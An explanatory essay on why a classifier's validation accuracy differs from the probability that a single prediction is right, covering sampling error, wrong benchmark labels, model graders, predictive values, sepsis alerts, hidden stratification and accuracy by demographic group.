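# Why a neural network's validation accuracy does not say how likely a single prediction is to be true

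## What validation accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Validation accuracy, a common measure of how well a neural network classifies things, is the share of examples in a set not used for training on which the network's output matches the recorded answer. Someone who uses the network usually wants to know how likely a single output is to be true, such as its output about one patient or one loan application. That probability can be much higher or much lower than the validation accuracy, and which it is cannot be determined from the validation accuracy alone. People readily confuse the two because both are percentages that have to do with being right.

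### How held-out testing works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples. A network that sorts its inputs into a fixed list of categories is a classifier. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, uses the example of a spam filter, whose input is the text of an email plus some data about it and whose output is "spam" or "not spam". Each example the developers collect also has a label, the answer somebody recorded for it, which the developers treat as correct when they score the network.

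Developers split their examples into a training set, which they use to tune the network, and a held-out set, which they set aside until the network is finished. Then they run the network on the held-out examples and count how often its output matches the label. They need the split because a large network can fit almost anything. Grote and colleagues point out that a deep network trained on pure noise will match its training examples and then fail on new ones, so a high score on the training set is little evidence that a network will do well on other examples.

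Many of the principles behind scoring models on unseen data appear in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). The practice became the norm after the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted a way to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress.

Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its developers hold out 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are labeled as showing a collapsed lung and 9,000 as not showing one. The network outputs "yes" or "no" for each image.

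| Invented example | Label: collapsed lung | Label: no collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network answers "yes" | 850 | 450 | 1,300 |
| Network answers "no" | 150 | 8,550 | 8,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The network flags 850 of the 1,000 positive cases and clears 8,550 of the 9,000 negative ones. Its predictions match the labels in 9,400 of 10,000 cases, a validation accuracy of 94%. The other 600 are 150 missed positives and 450 false alarms. Each mismatch lowers the accuracy by the same amount, regardless of how much it might harm a patient.

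Suppose also that nobody used these images to choose between versions of the network. Developers often break this condition. When they pick the version that scores highest on a set of images, its accuracy on those images tends to overstate its accuracy on new ones. Many developers therefore compare versions on a validation set and keep a separate test set that they use only once, at the end. Training also involves chance, for instance in the network's starting values, and *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that runs with unusually high accuracy on one set of test data did no better than average on a second. If a developer trains twenty copies of a network and publishes the best validation accuracy, that figure is partly due to luck.

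### How far off the 94% could be

The 94% figure is exact for these 10,000 images, but people usually want it to describe more than those images. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in tests of language models. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because a different sample of questions would have given a different score.

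Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for using the score on the validation set to estimate performance on the population. The held-out examples must be independent of the network, so it cannot have been trained on them. They must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. The second condition is easier to violate than it looks. If the 10,000 invented images came from 2,500 patients with four X-rays each, the network's successes and failures would tend to cluster by patient, and the images would typically carry less information than 10,000 independent draws.

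If the conditions do hold, the margin of error is easy to work out. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula, in which an accuracy p measured on N examples has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / N ).

For a validation accuracy of 94% measured on 10,000 examples, the standard error is about 0.24 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives 94% plus or minus about 0.5 points.

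Accuracy measured on a small test set is much less precise. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), on classifying autism, works through a score of 95.0% on 60 test subjects, which corresponds to 57 correct answers. One more mistake would have lowered the score to 93.3%, and the 95% interval runs from about 86.3% to 98.3%. The paper uses Wilson's interval, which is more reliable than the simple formula when there are few examples. In simulations with 100 examples, Bowyer and colleagues found that the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

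The simple formula fails when the network makes no mistakes, because p = 1 gives a standard error of zero even though the true error rate may be higher. A rule of thumb for this case is that if an event has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. The statistician Hanley set out the rule in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If the true error rate is r, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives a value close to 3/n for any n above about 30.

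Even if the hypothetical network had matched all 10,000 labels, its true error rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a hospital service that reads 100,000 X-rays a year could expect about 30 errors a year.

All of this concerns average accuracy. A held-out set of a million images would shrink the margin of error from half a point to about a twentieth of a point, but the doctor still wouldn't know how likely the network is to be right about her one X-ray. Imagine two populations of images. In the first, the network has a 94% chance of getting each image right. In the second, it is certain to be right on 94% of the images and certain to be wrong on the other 6%, so a patient whose image is in that 6% has no chance of a correct answer. Random samples from the two populations would give the same validation accuracy with the same margin of error, and counting correct answers could not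 distinguish them, however many images were sampled.

The confidence interval has a similar limitation. Grote and colleagues stress that its statistical guarantee holds only before the developers draw a sample. A large sample will probably be representative, but the one they drew may not be. The "95%" is the method's success rate over many repetitions and, like accuracy, does not guarantee success in any single case.

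### The average and the single case

Write X for an image that chance picks from the test population, Y for its label, and f(X) for the network's output. Validation accuracy estimates

P( f(X) = Y ),

the probability that output and label agree. The user, on the other hand, has a particular image x and wants

P( f(x) is true | x, f(x), K ).

The upright bar means "given", and K stands for whatever else the user knows: the patient's symptoms, say, or which machine took the picture.

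If the labels are correct and x comes from the same population as the validation images, overall accuracy is the average chance of a correct prediction across all the cases that might turn up. This average limits the individual chances only loosely. With an overall error rate of 6%, at most 12% of images can have an error chance of one half or more, because 12% times one half is already 6%. But the average does not show which images these are, and the model could be wrong on every image in a group as large as 600 of the 10,000 and still have 94% accuracy.

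Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, note that a model with a low average error can still make large errors on some types of input. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, give the example of a judge considering a bail request after a program predicts that the defendant is high risk. The program's guarantees cover only its average loss over the population that its training data represent, but the judge has to decide about one defendant and may have to give reasons for following the prediction or setting it aside. *Applying the Decisiveness and Robustness Metrics to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes "prediction accuracy", the number of correct predictions divided by the total, from "measured probability", the chance that a given decision is correct, judged by the classifier's record on similar items.

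Suppose a colleague picks an X-ray at random from the population that the developers tested on and runs the network, but shows the doctor neither the picture nor the answer. If the labels are correct, 94% is the right probability that the network got this X-ray right, give or take half a point of sampling error, because the doctor has no information that would allow a better estimate.

Then the colleague reads out the answer. If it is "yes", the top row of the invented table applies, and there the network was right in 850 of 1,300 cases, about 65%. If it is "no", the network was right in 8,550 of 8,700 cases, about 98%. Either way, 94% is now the wrong figure for the chance that this answer is correct. It became wrong as soon as the doctor heard the answer, and every user of a classifier knows the answer it gave.

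A fact is relevant here if learning it changes the probability that the answer is right. Many facts, such as the patient's file number, presumably don't change it. A doctor who hears "yes" and has only the overall accuracy, without the table behind it, may have no other figure to use. In that case 94% is a stopgap, and a bad one in the invented example, where it is nearly 29 points too high.

### One forecast for every case

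Using validation accuracy as the confidence in each output means giving every output the same confidence. A weather forecaster in a town where it rains on three days in ten could likewise announce a 30% chance of rain every morning. Over the years the forecasts would match the frequency of rain (statisticians would call them calibrated), but they wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day. Similarly, the 94% is correct for the 10,000 images taken together, but using it for each output means being as confident in the 450 false alarms as in the 8,550 correct clearances.

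It helps to see what the constant hides. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, show that one can write the accuracy of a medical test as a weighted sum in two ways. With the invented figures, sorting the images by what they show gives

0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 95% = 94%,

since the network was right on 85% of the collapsed lungs and 95% of the rest. Sorting them by what the network answered gives

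0.13 × 65.4% + 0.87 × 98.3% = 94%.

However the images are divided, whether by age, ward or machine, validation accuracy is the sum of each group's accuracy times its share of the held-out set. Large groups therefore affect it most. A program that answered "no" to every image would never find a collapsed lung, but it would score 0.10 × 0% + 0.90 × 100% = 90%, four points below the network.

Validation accuracy weights each kind of case by its share of the held-out set, so it depends on how someone assembled that set. Grunau and Linn rework a study of exercise electrocardiograms as a test for coronary disease, in which 227 of the 350 patients had the disease. The test was right for about 60% of the patients with the disease and 91% of those without it, for an overall accuracy of 71%. If those two rates stayed the same and only the mix of patients changed, the accuracy would be about 89% where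 5% have the disease and about 63% where 90% have it. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts students' marks. If some held-out students come from schools in the training data and others from new schools, the test accuracy averages over two different tasks, predicting marks at familiar schools and at unfamiliar ones, in proportions that depend on the sampling.

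A hospital that buys the invented network will have its own mix of patients, and perhaps images unlike any in the held-out set, so the network's average accuracy there may not be 94%. Even if the hospital were identical to the one that supplied the test data, the average would not give the probability that a single prediction is true. In addition, the count of 9,400 records how often the network's answers matched what somebody wrote down about each X-ray, and that person may have been wrong about the lung.

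## Checking what counted as correct in the test

What the invented network's 94% means depends on where the 10,000 labels came from. A radiologist may have examined each X-ray and labeled it "yes" or "no". More cheaply, a program may have searched the radiologists' original reports for the words "collapsed lung". Such a program can mislabel an X-ray if the report rules out a collapsed lung or describes an earlier image. The developers could also use later findings, such as a CT scan that showed air around the lung. These are usually better evidence, but they exist only for patients whom a doctor had a reason to scan, and the lung may have collapsed after the X-ray. When a network's outputs are free text, developers often use another model to judge whether an answer is right.

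### What 3% wrong labels can do

Suppose that 3% of the labels in the invented example are wrong, which is 300 of the 10,000. The task has only two possible answers, so wherever the label is wrong, the network either repeats the mistake or gives the right answer. Write a for the rate of agreement (94%), e for the share of wrong labels (3%), and s for the share of images on which the label is wrong and the network repeats it. The network is right when it agrees with a correct label, which happens on a share a − s of the images, and when it disagrees with a wrong one, which happens on a share e − s. Adding these gives

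true accuracy = a + e − 2s.

The share s can be anything from zero to e, so the network's true accuracy can be anywhere from 91%, if it repeats all of the mistakes, to 97%, if it repeats none.

People often assume something in between, that the network's errors have nothing to do with the labelers' errors. Call the true accuracy t. Network and label then agree when both are right, with probability t(1 − e), or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − t)e. Setting the sum equal to a and solving gives

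t = (a − e) / (1 − 2e) = 0.91 / 0.94 ≈ 96.8%.

Under this assumption the network repeats only about 10 of the 300 mistakes. That number is probably too low for a network trained on labels from the same source as the test labels. If the radiologists tended to overlook small collapses near the top of the lung, the network would have learned to answer "no" for such images, and the test would have counted those answers as correct.

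Wrong labels are a bigger problem for a doctor who has a "yes" from the network. The network gave 1,300 "yes" answers, and 850 of them, or 65%, matched the labels. If all 300 wrong labels were among the 450 apparent false alarms, the network would have been right in 1,150 cases, or 88%. If they were all among the 850 apparent hits, it would have been right in 550, or 42%. The 300 wrong labels can therefore change this figure by 23 points, compared with three points for the overall accuracy.

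### How many labels are wrong

ImageNet's labels have been studied the most closely. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its 50,000 validation images have long been the standard test for image classifiers. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for these images. They used six models to generate possible labels, and five human raters judged whether each of these labels, or the original one, fitted the photograph. By 2020, the best models' predictions matched the raters' judgments better than the original labels did.

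The models had apparently also learned which of several valid labels an ImageNet photograph was likely to have. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, but a photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard, which have their own classes. A model that chose at random among the valid labels would match the original label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. Two of the models that Beyer and colleagues tested matched it 71% of the time.

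*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. A program compared the labels with a model's predictions and flagged the suspicious ones. Five crowd workers judged each flagged example, or a sample of them where there were too many. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were errors by this rule. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of doodles.

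Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the photographs where the workers had agreed on a different label, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the old labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The stronger models had repeated more of the labelers' mistakes. The way the photographs were selected may explain some of this. The selection program relied on the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, so it could hardly flag a mistake that ResNet-50 also made.

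In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 photographs. They estimated that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. With the new labels, the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, an image model with supervised training on ImageNet, stayed at about 91%. But on 2,763 photographs that have one valid label and were originally given a wrong one, EVA-02 was right only 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%. The annotators could see models' suggestions, which may have biased the new labels somewhat toward such models' answers.

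### Answer keys for language models

In tests of language models, the label is an entry in an answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples of fifteen popular tests to make what they call "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model got wrong. In one arithmetic test, a question described 14 bags holding equal numbers of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the answer in the key was 2. On 300 problems from that test, models averaged 18.8 mistakes before the cleaning and 4.3 after it. The remaining mistakes were real errors by the models on easy questions, which had been hard to see while people could blame every failure on a bad key.

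Difficult tests tend to have worse answer keys. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors tried each question on several leading models, and in general only those that the models failed went forward. This favors questions with a wrong key, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail it. Reviewers did not have to verify every solution in full. After their own audits, the organizers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public questions. FutureHouse, an outside company that builds research software, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers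 are wrong*. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical answers to 16 of 99 questions.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba then checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on text-only questions where they had changed the question or the answer, and from 33% to 43% on the full text-only set. Models helped with the checking, so the repaired answer key may favor answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

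Label error rates vary a lot from test to test. The report on *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions, but the share removed ranged from 0.6% in one test to 18.2% in another. The general claim that benchmarks have a few percent of bad labels is therefore a poor guide to any particular benchmark.

### When no single label is right

Some labels are only one of several acceptable answers. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of ImageNet's photographs have more than one valid label, and they count a model as correct if it gives any of them. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam requires a value for the maximum number of load cycles in a fatigue calculation. The answer key uses ten million, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* points out that one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong.

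Experts also disagree about questions that do have an answer. Experts reviewing ImageNet labels for Northcutt and colleagues at first agreed on only 77% of the photographs and had to discuss the rest. The reported rate of disagreement also depends on the audit's rules. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the organizers give a rate of about 18% after several reviewers had looked at each question, and 25% if a single dissenting expert counts as disagreement.

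Before asking how likely an output is to be true, the user has to decide what would make it true. Whether a lung has collapsed is a fact about the patient. If three radiologists say "yes" and two say "no", the majority label may still be wrong, and the doctor wants the probability that the lung has collapsed, not the probability that most radiologists would say so. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", but which of the two a photograph shows is a matter of convention, so a fair test would accept either. For a question such as which of two replies is better written, there may be no fact beyond what competent readers prefer. In that case, a score can at most support an estimate of how many of them would agree with the output.

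### When a model does the grading

Humanity's Last Exam uses o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to decide whether a response matches the answer key. That is fairly easy for a grader, but judging an explanation is harder. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models mark students' science answers. On average, the models' verdicts matched the recorded ones in only about 69% to 78% of cases, depending on the subject and model size.

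One can correct a score for a grader's mistakes by measuring them on a sample that people have graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two rates: the grader's sensitivity q₁, the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity q₀, the share of wrong answers that it fails. A model with true accuracy t then gets an average score of

p = q₁t + (1 − q₀)(1 − t), so that t = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

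A grader that fails 10% of right answers and passes 30% of wrong ones would give a score of 66% to a model whose true accuracy is 60%, and 84% to a model whose true accuracy is 90%. It would overstate the weaker model's accuracy and understate the better one's. If the grader instead passes 97% of right answers and fails 97% of wrong ones, and the model scores 94%, the formula gives the 96.8% from the X-ray example. As in that example, the formula assumes that the grader is equally likely to make a mistake on any right answer, and equally likely to make one on any wrong answer.

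*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model at a time to grade other models' answers. It found that each grader inflated the scores of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The inflation tended to be greatest for models from the grader's own provider. Graders also underrated models stronger than themselves. The paper therefore recommends measuring error rates separately for each pair of grader and model.

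Adding more graders helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models graded the same items and were together equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected in the whole set. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders, and a stronger correlation among the most accurate ones (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). Models that answer questions also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen models did worse than the best single model.

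When automated graders agree with each other but not with a human label, it isn't always clear which is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper kind of automated grader and finds that the two make errors in the same places. It lists shared training and overly literal readings of instructions as possible causes, but also unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

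### Auditing the labels

The way to find out where between 91% and 97% the true accuracy lies is to recheck some of the labels. Wrong labels are usually more common where the network disagrees with them, so it makes sense to recheck a larger share of the disagreements. The auditor also needs a random sample of the cases where network and label agree. An audit of the invented X-rays might go like this:

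| Invented audit | Images | Rechecked | Labels found wrong | Estimate for all images in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and label agree | 9,400 | 940 | 10 | 100 |
| Network and label disagree | 600 | 300 | 100 | 200 |

The network loses credit for about 100 images on which it repeated the label's mistake and gains credit for about 200 on which it was right and the label was wrong. This gives 9,500 correct answers, a true accuracy of 95%. The estimate is rough, because 10 errors in 940 are compatible with anything from about 54 to 183 errors in the whole row.

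An auditor who rechecked only the disagreements would have found the 200, missed the 100, and reported 96%. In a two-class task, such an audit can only raise the score, since it can turn apparent mistakes into correct answers but never the reverse. It also leaves most of the images unexamined, and many of those can have wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review some of the ImageNet photographs that the program had not flagged. The label was wrong for 16% of them, though for more than half of these a second label fitted as well. Because unflagged photographs made up 89% of the set, the researchers raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

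Other audits have the same blind spot, and some acknowledge it. Beyer and colleagues kept the old label without checking it for the roughly half of photographs where all their models agreed with it. Vendrow and colleagues call their error counts a lower bound for the same reason, and *Jais 3* notes that its audit cannot detect a bad question that every selected model "answers correctly".

Better ways of flagging suspect labels may reduce the work of checking them, but they can still miss errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flag a question when stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match its answer key. Across seven benchmarks, 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong or debatable key, against 3% of the rest. But GPT-5.4 made those judgments by weighing the opinions of several strong models, so the 3% would not include wrong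 keys that strong models mistakenly agree with. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) checked its model-based signals against human experts and found that they caught only 22% to 44% of the flaws, though there were only nine flaws in total.

The people who recheck the labels should see neither the old label nor the network's answer, since either could sway them. They also need better evidence than the first labelers had. If a small collapse doesn't show on the X-ray, a second radiologist reading the same image will probably miss it too, and only something like a same-day CT scan can reveal the error. The auditor should sample "yes" and "no" answers separately, because wrong labels can affect them very differently.

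## Finding the error rate for this answer and this kind of case

When the invented network answers "yes", a doctor can ignore its record on the patients to whom it answered "no". In the original test, 65% of its "yes" answers were right, as were 98% of its "no" answers. The first figure is called the positive predictive value, and the second is the negative predictive value. From here on, the example treats the labels as correct.

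People often confuse them with two other figures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the network flags, here 85%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it clears, here 95%. Both take the patient's true condition as given, but the doctor is trying to infer that condition from the network's answer. Varoquaux's lecture slides, *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, advise evaluators to consider the probability of the condition given a positive answer, not the reverse.

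### From sensitivity to predictive value

Bayes' rule connects the two. If b is the base rate, the share of patients who have the condition, then

P( condition | "yes" ) = sensitivity × b / [ sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b) ].

The numerator is the share of all patients who have the condition and get a "yes". The denominator adds the share who get a "yes" without having it, so it covers everyone who gets a "yes". In the invented example, the first share is 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5% and the second is 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, which add up to 13%. Dividing 8.5 by 13 gives about 65%, as in the table.

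The rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A "yes" multiplies the odds of the condition by

sensitivity / (1 − specificity),

which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. For the invented network it is 0.85 / 0.05 = 17. One patient in ten had a collapsed lung, so the odds before the answer were 1 to 9. After a "yes" they are 17 to 9, and 17 / 26 is again 65%. As Varoquaux notes, the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how common the condition is, so it can be combined with the base rate of a new population.

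Suppose a clinic uses the network to screen people, only 1% of whom have a collapsed lung, and the network's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Invented example, 10,000 images | Original test, base rate 10% | Screening, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 850 | 85 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Missed cases | 150 | 15 |
| Correct "no" | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94.9% |
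| "Yes" answers that are right | 65% | 15% |
| "No" answers that are right | 98.3% | 99.8% |

The accuracy goes up because the network does better on healthy people and there are now more of them. But a "yes" is right in only 85 of 580 cases. The odds of illness start at 1 to 99, and a "yes" multiplies them by 17, so the patient is still much more likely to be healthy than ill. The program that always answers "no" scored 90% on the original test and would score 99% here, four points above the network.

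About 48% of the patients would need to have a collapsed lung for a "yes" to be right 94% of the time. At that base rate, a "no" would be right only 87% of the time.

Low predictive values are common in practice. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (2026) tested a program that reads X-rays. The program was right 8.3% of the time when it reported tuberculosis and 10.6% of the time when it reported lung cavities. The paper attributes these low rates to the rarity of both conditions in the patients tested. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of AI for detecting bleeding in brain scans, puts the positive predictive value at about 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients. The value is higher in groups such as trauma patients, more than a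 third of whom may have a bleed.

Both papers recommend such programs for ruling conditions out, because their negative answers are nearly always right. The X-ray program's negative predictive value was above 99.1% for every condition. But that figure has to be compared with the base rate. In the invented screening clinic, a program that always answers "no" has a negative predictive value of 99%. The network's is 99.8%, which lowers the chance that a patient with a "no" has the condition from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 630.

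### A sepsis alarm in hospital use

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days if doctors miss it. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Predictive values are calculated the same way for any classifier, so the example applies to neural networks even though the model's first version was a regression formula and its second is a collection of decision trees.

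Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports that 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It therefore caught 843, so about 12% of its alerts were correct.

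The same counts give an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 93% for a program that never raises an alert. A doctor also learned little from the absence of an alert, which raised the chance that a patient would not have sepsis from 93.4% before any score to 94.6%.

In its own tests, Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team removed scores from after that moment, since an alarm is of little use once the doctor has ordered antibiotics.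 Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

Epic released a new version in August 2022. It had started work in February 2021, before the Michigan paper came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. At each health system, they set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The accuracy column below is calculated from the other figures.

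| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Specificity | Alerts that were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 82% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 86% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 93% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 95% |

The new version was better than the old one at all four sites. At the same sensitivity, the old version's alerts were right only 7% to 14% of the time. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, specificity and accuracy of the four, but a lower predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. At all four sites, a program that never raised an alert would have been more accurate than the model.

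These predictive values refer to sepsis at any later point in the hospital stay, but a nurse may want to know whether her patient will develop it in the next four hours. When Wong and colleagues counted each score separately, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the alarm level were followed by sepsis within that time.

Testing a sepsis alarm is also harder when doctors receive its alerts. As the researchers applied Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so a doubtful alert could end up counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived.

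Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided the problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) by running the new version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. At an alarm level that caught 82% of sepsis cases, 11.4% of alerts were correct. Under the sepsis definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, which fewer patients meet, 6.8% were correct.

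Bayes' rule can carry a test result to a new hospital only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same there, and often they don't. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Epic's first sepsis model at nine hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.72 at a hospital where 4% of stays involved sepsis and 0.54, hardly better than chance, at one where 12% did. A change in the base rate alone would not change the AUC, so the hospitals must also have differed in the kinds of patients they had, or in how they treated and recorded them.

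### Patients who already have a chest drain

Sensitivity is also an average over different kinds of patient. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up on later X-rays. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs in the invented test set already had a drain, and that no image without a collapsed lung shows one. Suppose also that the network found 665 of the 700 with a drain, but only 185 of the 300 without.

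| Invented example | Drain visible | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, network answers "yes" | 665 | 185 |
| Collapsed lung, network answers "no" | 35 | 115 |
| No collapsed lung, network answers "yes" | 0 | 450 |
| No collapsed lung, network answers "no" | 0 | 8,550 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93.9% |
| "Yes" answers that are right | 100% | 29% |

A "yes" is always right when the picture shows a drain. Without a drain, it is right in 185 of 635 cases, or 29%. The doctor's undiagnosed patient has no drain, so the 65% from the full table is more than double the rate that applies to her. The patients with drains raised the figure to 65%, but they didn't need the network because a doctor had already found and treated their collapsed lungs.

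Accuracy differs by about one point between patients with and without drains, because nearly all the images without a drain show healthy lungs and the network clears most of them. An auditor who compared only these two accuracy figures would conclude that drains hardly mattered. The effect of drains shows up only when the auditor also separates the "yes" answers from the "no" answers.

The split also changes the screening figure. People who come for screening don't have chest drains, so the network's sensitivity for them would be closer to 62% (185 of 300) than to 85%. With a base rate of 1%, it would find about 62 of 100 collapsed lungs and raise the same 495 false alarms. A "yes" would then be right about 11% of the time rather than 15%.

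The example is based on a real finding. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then checked the collapsed lungs in the test set and found that 80% had one. The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its positive predictive value was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

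The exact figures deserve some caution because a program extracted the labels in this collection from radiologists' reports and nobody verified them image by image, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out. But the direction of the gap matters most. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed it.

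Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for a class that contains different kinds of case that the labels don't separate. They found it in hip fractures too. A network with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures, but 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Here the weak groups were small, with 38 subtle fractures out of 643, so they had little effect on the total.

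### Groups of people

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of accuracy by group, tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined their skin types.

| Program | Accuracy overall | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, lighter-skinned men |
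|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

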